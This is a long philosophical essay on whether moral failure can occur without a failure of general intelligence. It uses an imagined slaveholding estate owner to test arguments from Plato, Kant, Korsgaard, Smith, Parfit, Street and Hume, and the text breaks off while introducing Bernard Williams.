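# Can moral failure occur without a failure of general intelligence?

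## What counts as moral failure and as general intelligence

Whether an intelligent agent can go badly wrong about morality is a question in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. The agent may be a person, a whole society or something that isn't human. Plato's Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, so vice is always a sort of ignorance. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, held that we use reason to serve our desires and cannot condemn them by reason alone. Philosophers still divide along roughly this line. Much of the disagreement comes from the terms, because "moral failure" and "intelligence" each cover several different things, and someone can consistently answer yes under one pair of meanings and no under another.

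### Four kinds of moral failure

An imaginary estate owner lives in a society that permits slavery. He is capable by any ordinary standard. He reads Latin and French, keeps exact accounts, and has drained a marsh that his father tried and failed to drain. He needs money for a mill, so he sells a twelve-year-old boy to a buyer two hundred miles away. The boy's mother stays on the estate. The sale could have at least four different explanations.

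The seller may hold the false principle that people of the boy's descent exist to serve people of the seller's, and that an owner may sell them as he sells cattle. The sale would follow from that principle without any further mistake.

He might instead have a sound principle and misapply it. Suppose he sincerely believes that nobody should break up a family for money. He knows all the facts about the boy and the mother, but he thinks of the sale as a kind of apprenticeship, like the one his nephew served at that age. It never occurs to him that the principle covers this case.

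He may instead be blind to something that matters. He would apply his decent principle properly if he noticed what he was doing to the mother, but he has never wondered whether she feels about her son as his wife feels about theirs. This blindness may be innocent, or he may have chosen not to know what he could and should know, which philosophers call affected ignorance.

Or he knows perfectly well that the sale is wrong, and he wants the mill more.

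An onlooker sees the same sale in all four cases, which makes it hard to learn about moral failure from conduct. The kinds also overlap in real people. A man with a false principle about whose suffering counts will find it easy never to look at the suffering, and a man who knows he is doing wrong has a motive to find a principle that excuses him. The distinction is still useful because the kinds differ in how much they look like errors of thinking. Confusing a sale with an apprenticeship resembles a mistake in reasoning. Selling the boy while knowing it is wrong does not, at least on its face, although some philosophers argue that it hides one. The false principle is hard to classify, and most of the argument is about it.

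### Three meanings of intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many domains. For people, this is roughly what IQ tests measure. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 researchers, gives a similar definition that also includes planning, abstract thought and the grasp of complex ideas. Scholars still contest the statement's claims about racial groups. Its definition of intelligence is less controversial, though four of the researchers who declined to sign rejected the concept of general intelligence. The concept is based on the finding that scores on different parts of an IQ test, such as vocabulary, memory, analogies and spatial puzzles, correlate positively. The review *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* explains that psychologists use these correlations to derive a single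 composite, called *g*.

Gottfredson and her co-signatories say that IQ tests do not measure character and were not designed to. They also report a modest but consistent link between IQ and keeping the law. This link doesn't help much with the estate owner, who has broken no law.

People also use "intelligence" to mean skill at getting what one wants. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. The estate owner seems to have plenty of it, since he gets his mill.

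The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career arguing that this skill is different from a high IQ. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) divide rationality into an instrumental part, acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and an epistemic part, holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They point out that IQ tests contain no items that look like measures of decision making, so whether intelligent people are also rational has to be tested separately. They test it with puzzles from the research programme on biases in judgement that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. In the best known of the later puzzles, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer 10 pence, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard who could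 do the sum but didn't stop to check. The correct answer is 5 pence.

In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich calls the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia". He explains it by distinguishing capacity from habit. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, treat intelligence as a set of capacities such as working memory and perceptual speed. In their view, rationality is broader than intelligence because it requires both these capacities and what they call thinking dispositions, such as collecting information before making up one's mind or looking for other points of view.

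How closely rationality and intelligence are related depends on how one measures them. Stanovich and West report correlations of about .20 to .35 between intelligence and many single tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so differences in one would account for roughly 4 to 12 per cent of the differences in the other. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) found a closer connection. They gave 331 people a battery of tests and used a statistical method that extracts what several tests have in common, which reduces the effect of noise in any one test. The underlying rationality and intelligence factors correlated at .54, or about 29 per cent of shared variation. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it is far from showing that the two are identical. I would not treat .54 as the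 final figure, because the study used only four rationality tests, compared with twenty subtests in Stanovich's own later instrument, and the common factor underlay performance on only some of the four.

The most important result for moral questions concerns myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments and evidence in favour of what one already thinks. Stanovich and West report that in university samples this bias is virtually independent of intelligence. Stanovich and Toplak add the puzzling finding that people who score high on a questionnaire about open-mindedness are better at avoiding most other biases, but not this one. An estate owner reading an abolitionist pamphlet would need to resist myside bias, and nothing in these findings suggests that his skill in Latin or book-keeping would help.

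All of these tests take people's goals as given. Under a more demanding idea of reason, the goals themselves can be irrational. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, finds this contrast in the work of the social theorist Jon Elster. Elster's thin theory of rationality requires only that a person choose well among her options, given her preferences, while his broad theory also requires her preferences and beliefs to be rational. *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) describes one way to assess preferences, by comparing what a person wants with what she wants to want. If the estate owner wants the profit from the sale but wishes he didn't, his preferences conflict, and a rational person would try to bring them into line. The paper distinguishes the mental ability to make this comparison from the motive to make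 it, so someone could have the ability and never use it.

This is still a test of consistency. A slaveholder who wants to dominate others, and is glad to have that desire, passes it. We could fault his reasoning only if reasoning can establish which ends are worth having, and philosophers dispute whether it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists among the field's main questions whether the norms of deliberation let us criticise our ends or only our means.

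Some definitions of intelligence unintentionally settle this question. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research on the two subjects, notes that psychologists have no agreed definition, but approvingly quotes one on which people show intelligence chiefly by reaching right answers rather than wrong ones. If ethics has right answers, that definition makes the estate owner's false principle a failure of intelligence without any evidence about how he reasons. The question remains open only if we can judge someone's intelligence before considering his morals.

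### Three answers

One answer is that moral failure always involves a defect of intellect. The view is most natural for moral rationalists, who hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason. They can say that the estate owner reasoned badly somewhere about the boy, or failed to reason at all, and that his success with the marsh is no evidence against this. They needn't claim that he would do badly on an IQ test, and hardly anyone does.

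A more cautious answer is that the estate owner's mind is at fault, but in a special capacity that general intelligence doesn't cover. The usual candidate is moral imagination, the ability to picture other people's situations, and alternatives to current practice, in ways that bear on what one ought to do. *Intelligence and Moral Development* quotes at length the psychologist Andrew Shtulman, who thinks this ability starts out parochial and self-interested in children and may stay that way without instruction. He says children have to learn, among other things, that the way things are is not always the way they ought to be. The review connects this with "mindware", a word Stanovich borrowed for the rules and habits of thought that people learn. A clever person can lack a piece of mindware or have a faulty version of it. Perhaps nobody taught the estate owner to ask whether the arrangements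 he was born into were right, and perhaps cleverness alone doesn't lead people to ask.

The last answer is that moral failure need not involve any intellectual defect. The estate owner sees the mother's grief and reasons without error, but cares about other things. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for such agents, since it holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (a thing wanted for its own sake). So does the view that practical reason consists entirely in fitting means to ends. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, notes that on this view being moral is not always rational, and that some philosophers think a proper understanding of instrumental rationality gives us grounds to reject the view.

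The claim that moral failure always involves a failure of general intelligence has to hold for all four stories about the sale, including the one where the owner knows it is wrong. A single clear counterexample would refute it, but finding one is harder than it sounds, because a rationalist can suspect a hidden error in any proposed case. The answer may also differ between kinds of moral failure. One could reasonably think that misapplied principles are failures of intellect, that blindness is a failure of imagination, and that knowing wrongdoing is neither.

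### What "mistaken" means

Philosophers disagree about what "false principle" could mean. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the principle that one may own people is false, and it would be false even if everyone accepted it. But realism could be true whether or not intelligence helps people detect such falsehoods.

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society or outlook. If the estate owner's society endorses slavery, his principle may be correct by its standards and wrong by ours, with no further standard to settle the matter. He can still make moral mistakes by misreading what his society's code implies. Constructivists hold that the true moral principles are the ones that some suitable procedure of reasoning would yield, such as agreement among everyone the principles affect. On this view,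 his principle is mistaken if the procedure would not yield it, and the enslaved would have obvious reasons to refuse it. This brings moral error close to error of reasoning, though how close depends on what the procedure includes. If it only works out what follows from a person's existing values, a consistent slaveholder's principle might pass.

Expressivists think that moral claims mainly express attitudes and do not describe facts. An expressivist who calls the principle mistaken is expressing her opposition to it, and perhaps to the whole way of feeling that produced it. Most expressivists insist that she can do so with complete sincerity. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, hold that moral claims are meant to describe facts but are all false, because there are no moral facts. On their view, "I have a right to own this boy" and "he has a right to be free" are both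 false.

On error theory, then, the estate owner's moral beliefs are no falser than the abolitionist's. But a relativist or an error theorist can still find a principle repugnant and ask whether a very intelligent agent might live by it. This is one reason to count holding a false *or repugnant* principle as moral failure. That psychological question makes sense on any of these views, but only some of them also allow the claim that the agent has got something wrong.

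### One person's error and a whole society's

If the estate owner were the only man in the district who thought it acceptable to sell children, we would look for an explanation in him. His neighbours would have had much the same schooling and come to a different view, so perhaps he is cruel or deluded, or has talked himself into it. But in a slaveholding society most people accept and teach the principle, and he probably acquired it as he acquired his language. Differences in intelligence can't explain why he holds it, because quick and slow people around him hold it too.

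It is usually sensible to believe what one's teachers and neighbours believe. Someone who adopts a terrible error this way may have reasoned no worse than someone who adopts a true belief in a luckier society. This shifts attention to the society, including who profits from the shared principle, who gets to teach, and whose objections people hear. Accounts of what a slave society "believed" commonly leave out the enslaved, who knew slavery best and had every reason to dissent. It is also unclear how a society's cleverest members would respond to the shared principle. They might see through it sooner than others, or they might write its best defences.

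### What the evidence could settle

Philosophical argument could settle whether high intelligence is compatible with repugnant principles. If someone proved that reasoning well commits an agent to caring about others, examples of clever villains would not refute the proof, and we would have to conclude that the villains were reasoning badly. Argument can't establish how common such cases are. The analysis of imagination is partly a matter of where to draw boundaries, and it could settle whether an owner's failure to picture the mother's grief is a failure of intelligence or of something else.

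Stories about intelligent aliens with other moralities could show that readers find the description of such a creature coherent, but not that one could exist. Historical examples have the advantage of involving real people. If slavery is wrong, a single learned and able defender of it is enough to show that ability and learning don't guarantee sound principles. The records will seldom show which of the four stories applies to him.

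Surveys and experiments could establish whether people with higher test scores tend to judge moral questions differently, and by how much. But a tendency can't settle whether moral failure always involves a failure of general intelligence, and researchers have to decide beforehand which judgements count as better. Unlike surveys, clinical cases can show that moral conduct and IQ depend on at least partly different things in the brain, if an injury changes a patient's conduct but not their IQ. Even then, it may remain unclear whether the patient has lost an emotion or a form of understanding. With language models, researchers can change the training and observe whether skill and apparent values change together, an experiment that would be unethical on people. How much the results bear on the question depends on whether a language model has values in the relevant sense, which researchers dispute.

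## Arguments that moral error is an error of reason

Moral rationalists have to show that the estate owner who sells the boy makes a mistake of reasoning, and they have located the mistake in different places. Plato's Socrates placed it in the owner's judgment of what is good for himself. Immanuel Kant placed it in the principle the owner acts on, and some of Kant's successors placed it in the owner's idea of what makes anything worth wanting. Each argument applies to some wrongdoers, but for each it is possible to describe a wrongdoer who seems not to make the mistake.

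### Nobody does wrong knowingly

In Plato's *Meno*, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1924, Meno claims that some people desire bad things while knowing that they are bad. Socrates talks him out of it with a few questions:

1. Someone who desires a bad thing either takes it for good or knows that it is bad.
2. If he takes it for good, what he really desires is something good, and he has mistaken what will supply it.
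3. If he knows that it is bad, he knows that it will harm him when he gets it, and that harm makes people miserable.
4. Nobody wants to be miserable.
5. So nobody desires a bad thing knowing that it is bad.

Meno perhaps gives in too quickly, because "bad" in this argument means bad for the person who gets the thing. The estate owner's sale is bad for a boy and his mother, but the owner gets a mill. For the argument to apply to him, Socrates needs a further premise, that injustice harms the unjust man more than any gain from it could benefit him. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that nobody knowingly acts against their own interests. Plato defends the premise chiefly in the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*.

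In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates admits that most people think a man can know what is best, be able to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes him. He says they treat knowledge like a slave that any passion can drag about. In reply, he gets the common man to agree that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. People call some pleasures bad only because disease or poverty follows, and they call surgery and military service good only because health or safety follows. "Pleasure" and "good" then name the same thing, so we can replace one word with the other in the common explanation. Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at the result, which is that a man does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because the *good* overcomes him.

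Socrates argues that a man who gives in to temptation must be accepting a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good. He does so because he misjudges their size. Near things look bigger than distant ones, so tonight's wine seems larger than tomorrow's headache. An art of measurement that corrects for distance would save us from this error, and since measurement is a kind of knowledge, what people call weakness is really ignorance. This argument comes closer than any other argument for rationalism to making wrongdoing a failure of general intelligence, because clever people ought to be good at comparing quantities at different distances.

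The argument is weak at a step that Socrates hardly defends. He says that the greater pleasure is always to be preferred, and then carries on as if he had shown that a man who has weighed correctly will prefer it. People who believe in weakness of will think that someone can judge one option best and choose another. A smoker can correctly estimate her risk of lung cancer and still light the cigarette. The cigarette's nearness may affect her desire without changing her estimate, much as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Socrates thinks that measurement would rob the appearance of its power, but that is a claim about human psychology, which he can't establish by swapping words.

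Aristotle thought that Socrates' view that no one knowingly acts against what is best plainly contradicted how people behave. But he partly agreed with Socrates, saying that while the passion lasts, a weak-willed man has his knowledge only in the way that a drunk reciting the verses of Empedocles does. Many later philosophers accept that weakness of will is real and call it irrational, since a smoker who thinks she should quit but keeps smoking acts against her own judgement about what to do.

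A rationalist could say the same of an estate owner who sells the boy and hates himself for it. But the owner who knowingly puts his mill first may have no regrets. If he has decided that the mill matters more to him than being in the right, he is acting on his judgement, not out of weakness. Anyone who wants to fault his reasoning has to show that reason requires him to put morality first.

### The false promise

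Kant tried to show that moral error is an error of reason. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tests an action by its maxim, the principle on which the person actually acts. The test is whether the person could act on the maxim and at the same time will that everyone act on it, as if it were a law of nature.

One of Kant's examples is a man who needs a loan and knows he will never be able to repay it, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to. His maxim is that when he believes himself short of money, he will borrow and promise to repay, though he knows he never will. If everyone in distress did this by a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises. The man would be willing a world in which these promises get nobody any money, while relying on one to get his loan. Kant concludes that the maxim contradicts itself as soon as it becomes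 universal.

Other maxims fail because a person can conceive of everyone acting on them but can't will it. A prosperous man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world where everybody does the same, and Kant even says the human race could get by in it. But the man can't will that world, because he may need help one day and would have left himself no hope of getting it.

This argument has two premises. The first is that reason requires us to act only on maxims we could will as universal laws, and the second is that the false promiser couldn't will his maxim as one. Kant defends the second persuasively. But the argument depends mostly on the first, and he says at this point in the book that he has not yet proved that any such requirement exists.

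Kant also says that when we break a duty, we don't want our maxim to become a universal law. We want the opposite law to stand, but we allow ourselves an exception, perhaps only this once. If we considered the matter purely from the standpoint of reason, we would find a contradiction in our own will. Since we consider it partly from the standpoint of inclination, Kant finds no actual contradiction, only inclination resisting what reason prescribes. So the false promiser needn't be confused about anything. He correctly sees that his trick works because most other people keep their word. But he refuses to treat himself as one person among others, and a critic will ask why that is a defect of reason and not simply of fairness.

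### From my humanity to yours

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, has spent decades on an answer. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, returns to an argument that she first published in 1986 and later expanded. In the expanded form it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Once they have asked, they can't go ahead without endorsing it.
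2. They endorse it in the light of some description under which they value themselves, such as father, farmer or Christian.
3. Any such identity has a hold on them only because they are human beings, creatures who need some identity of this kind in order to have reasons at all.
4. So anyone who treats anything as a reason already values his own humanity, meaning his capacity to choose his ends by reflection.
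5. Anyone who values his own humanity must value everyone's.

Readers have doubted that the first three steps lead to the fourth. People need oxygen to enjoy music, but nobody infers that oxygen deserves respect. Similarly, humanity might be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. Korsgaard now replies that she doesn't need a general principle about conditions. She says that to value a person is to confer value on what that person chooses or cares about. The estate owner treats his mill as worth having only because he wants it, which shows that he values himself.

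Even if he does, Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone won't make him value the boy. It only requires him to admit that the boy's wishes give the boy reasons, just as his own wishes give him reasons, and this leaves the two of them at odds.

Korsgaard's further argument borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who denied that anyone could have a language that nobody else could possibly understand. She thinks reasons are public in the way meanings are. If the boy's mother asks the owner how he would like it if somebody did this to him, he can't hear her words as mere noise, even if he would prefer to. He realises that in her place he would resent it and would think the other man had an obligation to stop. By understanding her he has acknowledged that she is someone, and so, on Korsgaard's view, she has given him a reason.

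This step has drawn the most criticism. The owner may understand the mother perfectly and still treat her words only as information to plan around. She is going to cause trouble, so it would be prudent to send the boy away while she is out in the fields. Korsgaard anticipates a similar objection from an egoist, who says Korsgaard has only described a psychological fact, that people find it hard to ignore one another. She answers with everyday cases of people reasoning together. When a student and a teacher agree to meet at three the next day, she says, they are reaching one shared decision, and the egoist has to redescribe it as two private calculations that happen to coincide. This explains well how people arrange a meeting, but it is much less convincing about a slave auction, where one side has no part in the decision.

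In *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, Ben-Moshe notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's reliance on public reasons, and offers a replacement drawn from Adam Smith's moral philosophy. On this version, valuing my own perspective, and the reasons I have from within it, commits me to valuing yours. Ben-Moshe claims only a qualified form of the conclusion and describes the defence as sentimentalist, so a rationalist who accepted it would be relying on a tradition that founds morality on feeling.

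### A slaveholder who draws a line

A slaveholder could be more careful than the estate owner. He could believe that only people of his own descent are persons in the sense that matters, apply this belief without exception, and not deceive himself about anything.

Kant's universal law test has difficulty with him. His maxim is to sell slaves of a certain descent whenever he needs capital. If everyone in his position did the same, the result would be a slave market, which is what he already has. A false promise stops working once everyone knows about it, because it depends on the victim's trust. Slavery depends on force, and it doesn't weaken when the victims know what to expect. Nor does he rob himself of anything he might need, as the man who refuses to help others does, because the maxim mentions a descent that isn't his. (R. M. Hare's fanatic, who would accept the same treatment for himself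 if he turned out to have the wrong ancestors, is harder still to catch.)

A Kantian will object that the slaveholder has tailored the maxim to suit himself. Philosophers have long known that a bad maxim can pass the test if it includes enough particulars. Kantians have a decent reply in the case of promises. If the tailored maxim were a universal law, the lender would know the particulars too and would keep his money. But that reply again depends on trust, so to deal with slavery, the Kantian needs a rule about which descriptions a maxim may include. A rule that simply excludes descent as irrelevant assumes what the slaveholder denies.

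Another of Kant's formulas is to treat humanity in any person always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures*, points out that he identifies humanity with our rational nature. This formula matters more to his ethics than the false promise example might suggest. According to a translator's note to the *Groundwork*, when Kant later set out a system of ethical duties, he connected only the duty of beneficence with universal law and derived the other fifteen from humanity as an end in itself.

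To deny that this formula covers the boy, the slaveholder has to say that the boy isn't rational, but his own conduct is evidence against that. He gives the boy instructions, expects him to follow them, punishes disobedience and takes precautions against escape, none of which would make sense if the boy were a mere tool. So a man who excludes slaves by claiming that they lack reason has made a factual mistake that he had the evidence to correct. Korsgaard's argument also counts against excluding the boy. If the slaveholder's ends matter because he can choose ends, it is hard to see why the boy's don't.

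He could draw the line elsewhere, however. He may grant that the boy reasons as well as his own son does, but say that what matters is being one of us, not being able to reason. Korsgaard would ask him why that matters, and she thinks an honest answer leads back to what all human beings need. He can reply that it matters to him and that he isn't looking for a deeper reason. This answer is ugly, but it contains no contradiction. The remaining objection is that his line is arbitrary, and rationalists disagree with their critics about whether an arbitrary preference can be irrational when the person is consistent and knows the facts.

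### Where fully rational people would end up

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a consistent slaveholder could be mistaken about his own reasons. For Smith, having a reason to do something means that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has deliberated well, which includes making his desires more coherent and unified.

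Smith adds that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they think they are disagreeing and that someone is right, rather than each reporting their own tastes. So talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation, whatever they wanted to begin with. On Smith's account, moral requirements are among the things they would converge on. If the slaveholder would lose his attachment to his line by becoming fully rational, he is wrong about his reasons now.

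On Smith's argument, moral talk presupposes that fully rational people would converge, and he accepts that this could be false. If they wouldn't converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes, and moral claims fail too. He is hopeful that they would, partly because argument has produced agreement on moral questions that once divided people. Slavery gives this hope uncertain support. Its defenders in the United States gave it up after losing a war, so argument alone can't explain the result.

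A more basic doubt is that people who revise their desires have to begin with the ones they have, and nothing seems to guarantee that those who start far apart will end up agreeing. The usual example is Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, an imagined emperor who wants above all to make others suffer. Some philosophers also cite psychopaths as real people who are unmoved by moral reasons. Smith can answer that Caligula's desires would not survive proper deliberation. But if "proper" deliberation means more than removing errors of fact and logic, he has to explain what else it requires. If it doesn't, Caligula's desires seem to survive it.

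Smith's fully rational person is very different from a clever one. Somebody with all the relevant true beliefs would know what the next ten years will be like for the boy's mother. No human being has all those beliefs, however high their IQ, so even if fully rational people would converge, we could infer little about what the ablest actual slaveholders were likely to conclude.

### Pain on a Tuesday

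In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man whose preferences seem irrational although he makes no error of fact or logic. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that somebody else will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

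Parfit concluded that reason can condemn what people want as well as how they pursue it. Nothing is wrong with the man's beliefs, and he pursues his aims efficiently, yet his preference is irrational. One explanation is that a scientist shouldn't add an exception to a law for no reason, and perhaps a person shouldn't add one to his concerns. If that is right, ignoring someone's pain because "he isn't one of us" begins to look like ignoring one's own because "it will be a Tuesday", since neither fact changes how much a whipping hurts.

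The American philosopher Sharon Street replied in 2009 with the paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street is an antirealist about value. According to *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a set of notes for a Harvard seminar, she defines this as the view that no normative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes, such as desire and approval. On such a view, someone whose attitudes are consistent with each other and with the facts has made no mistake, however odd those attitudes are. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. She thinks the Tuesday man looks irrational mainly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail.

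*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical reply to Street from the same year, sets out her two ways to fill in the story. In the first, as in Parfit's original, the man's indifference lapses at midnight, and on Tuesday morning he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged. His earlier self has plotted against his Tuesday self, who tries to undo the plot, almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. In the second, he remains indifferent on Tuesdays too. He feels pain but stays calm about it, as a Buddhist monk might with hot coals, and perhaps he doesn't really suffer. Street calls this man Indy and argues that he isn't obviously irrational.

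According to the reply, Indy's calm doesn't depend on what day he thinks it is. If he were locked up without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So his Tuesday pains may differ from his other pains, and he may be responding to that difference. A fair test needs a man whose pains feel the same all week and who discounts some of them purely because of the day they fall on.

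Suppose we offer Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Wednesday session would give him moderate suffering. The Tuesday session would give him intense suffering, and would convince him that it was Wednesday if he would otherwise detach himself. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

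This seems right about Indy. Street made her eccentric easier to accept partly by changing what he goes through. But this doesn't prove that a man who picks the Tuesday session has made a mistake. That claim rests on intuition, and Street could say that the man is coherent and extremely strange. Many readers will find this hard to believe, which is some evidence that our idea of rationality includes more than coherence, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

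Even if Parfit is right that the Tuesday man is irrational, that doesn't settle whether the slaveholder is. The Tuesday man ignores his own future pain. An egoist could call this irrational and still hold that other people's pain gives him no reasons. The version in which the indifference lapses at midnight is closer to slavery, because the earlier self imposes agony on someone who will object to it. But in that version the man seems to be wronging somebody, and it is less clear that he is irrational. Unlike the Tuesday man, the slaveholder also profits from the distinction he draws, which makes it easier to understand but no easier to justify.

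### Cleverness and the nation of devils

Even if one of these arguments works, the kind of reason the slaveholder lacks or defies may have little to do with his intelligence. Some of the philosophers who tied morality most closely to reason carefully distinguished it from intelligence.

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is close to instrumental rationality. He praises cleverness when its goal is noble but calls it villainy when the goal is base. Practical wisdom requires cleverness and also a correct view of what is worth aiming at, which Aristotle thinks vice distorts. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also remarks that young people can excel at geometry and mathematics but not be practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations and they haven't lived long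 enough to know many. He says Socrates was right that the virtues need practical wisdom but wrong that they are merely forms of it. On this account, the estate owner can drain his marsh, learn Latin and get top scores on any test, yet still lack practical wisdom, which Aristotle counts as an intellectual virtue.

Kant makes a similar distinction in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he says that even a nation of devils could establish a state, as long as they had understanding. They would need laws that set each one's selfishness against the others', and an intelligent devil could see the advantage of living under such laws. Kant says this arrangement can make someone a good citizen without making him morally good.

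William Clohesy reads Kant as giving the devils only theoretical reason, the capacity to understand how the world works. Bark (2025), in *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?*, objects that the devils may need only this capacity for the task but still have others, just as a musician needs to read music to play a piece but can also think in other ways. Bark argues that creatures with theoretical reason alone would pursue whatever nature made them want and could never ask whether they should. They would be more like machines than devils, and nobody could hold them accountable. They would also make poor citizens, because any chance of getting away with a crime would tempt them to commit it, so the law would have to be almost infallible.

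On Bark's reading, a devil is evil only if it can set its own ends and chooses self-interest over what morality demands. Bark uses Kant's example of a doctor and a poisoner, who may use the same drug with equal skill, so technique alone doesn't distinguish them. If Bark is right, moral failure isn't a lack of practical reason, because a creature must have practical reason before it can fail morally.

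In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant explains such a failure through what he calls radical evil. He thinks everyone recognises the moral law and also cares about their own happiness. A good person pursues happiness only as far as morality allows. A bad person reverses this order in his maxims, obeying morality only as far as it suits his happiness, though he may never break a law or do anything his neighbours would notice. Kant denies that this evil is rooted in bodily desire or in a corruption of the reason that gives us the moral law. The wrongdoer still knows through reason what he ought to do but chooses to rank it second, and Kant holds him responsible for that choice.

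### What rationalists can still claim

A rationalist can therefore hold that immorality is contrary to reason without claiming that immoral people are unintelligent. If practical wisdom includes having the right ends, as in Aristotle's version, then everyone with wrong ends lacks it, and no clever villain could be a counterexample. But the theory also doesn't explain the villain's immorality unless it can show how someone without practical wisdom might have reasoned his way to better ends. Kant's version fits a slaveholder who knows that selling a slave is wrong, since it describes him as defying his reason. It has more trouble with a sincere believer in slavery. Kant would have to say that such a man recognises the moral law at some level and has persuaded himself to ignore it. That must have been true of some slaveholders, but we have no reason to assume it was true of all of them.

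Ordinary intelligence can help correct some of these errors. It could help a slaveholder see that people who plan escapes can reason, or that breaking up a family is the same act whether he calls it a sale or an apprenticeship, though he would have to want to see it. If he accepts every fact, applies his rule without exception and still cares only about his own kind, he is making no mistake that ordinary intelligence could correct. Korsgaard, Smith and Parfit each give grounds for suspecting that his reason is still at fault, but each relies on a premise that he could reject without making any mistake that an intelligence test would detect.

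## Arguments that high intelligence can go with any values

David Hume thought that reason alone cannot condemn what a person cares about. If a slaveholder has every fact right and applies his rule consistently, Hume would say that reasoning better would not correct him, and that anything still wrong with him lies in what he cares about. Later moral philosophers, and more recently writers on artificial intelligence, built on this idea to argue that an agent could have any level of intelligence and want almost anything.

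### Reason as the slave of the passions

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he means desires as well as emotions. Reason, as he describes it, works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers what causes what. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt, and he wouldn't care about the sum if he didn't. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another can't matter to somebody who is indifferent to both.

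The second claim follows from the first. Only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so if reason can't supply one, it can't restrain one. When we say that a man's reason got the better of his temper, Hume thinks a calm passion has overcome a violent one. Benevolence and kindness to children are often calm, and because they disturb the mind so little, people mistake them for reason. The estate owner's neighbour may decide calmly that the boy should stay with his mother. On Hume's account, kindness moves the neighbour, and the calmness of the decision doesn't make it more rational than the sale.

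Hume also argues that a passion can't be true or false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. His anger, he says, no more refers to other things than his thirst or his height does. A passion therefore can't contradict reason. We can call one unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads us to choose means that won't work. Even then the fault is in the belief, and the passion gives way once someone corrects that belief. For example, I stop wanting a fruit when you convince me that it tastes foul.

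From this Hume concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. The second example is quoted less often but matters just as much, because it shows that Hume isn't saying reason favours selfishness. He also says that it isn't contrary to reason for someone to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater. On this view, the preferences of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays wouldn't be contrary to reason either.

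Hume still thinks we are right to condemn people like the man who saves his finger, and he thinks we do so through sentiment.

Hume's comparison between anger and height is poor, though. Someone angry about the sale of the boy is angry *at* the owner *for* something. Hume can reply that only the accompanying belief refers to the owner, and only that belief can be mistaken. But part of the belief may be that the owner has wronged the boy. If such beliefs can be true or false, as moral realists think, a passion can depend on a moral error as well as a factual one, and Hume's two loose senses of "unreasonable" don't cover all the cases. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he argues that moral distinctions don't come from reason, but that argument relies on the claim that reason can't move us. A realist who rejects that claim can reject both arguments.

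### What the owner has a reason to do

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave Hume's view its most influential modern form in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He begins with a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes his bottle contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but Williams denies that he does. Williams concludes that people's reasons depend on what they want once their false beliefs are corrected.

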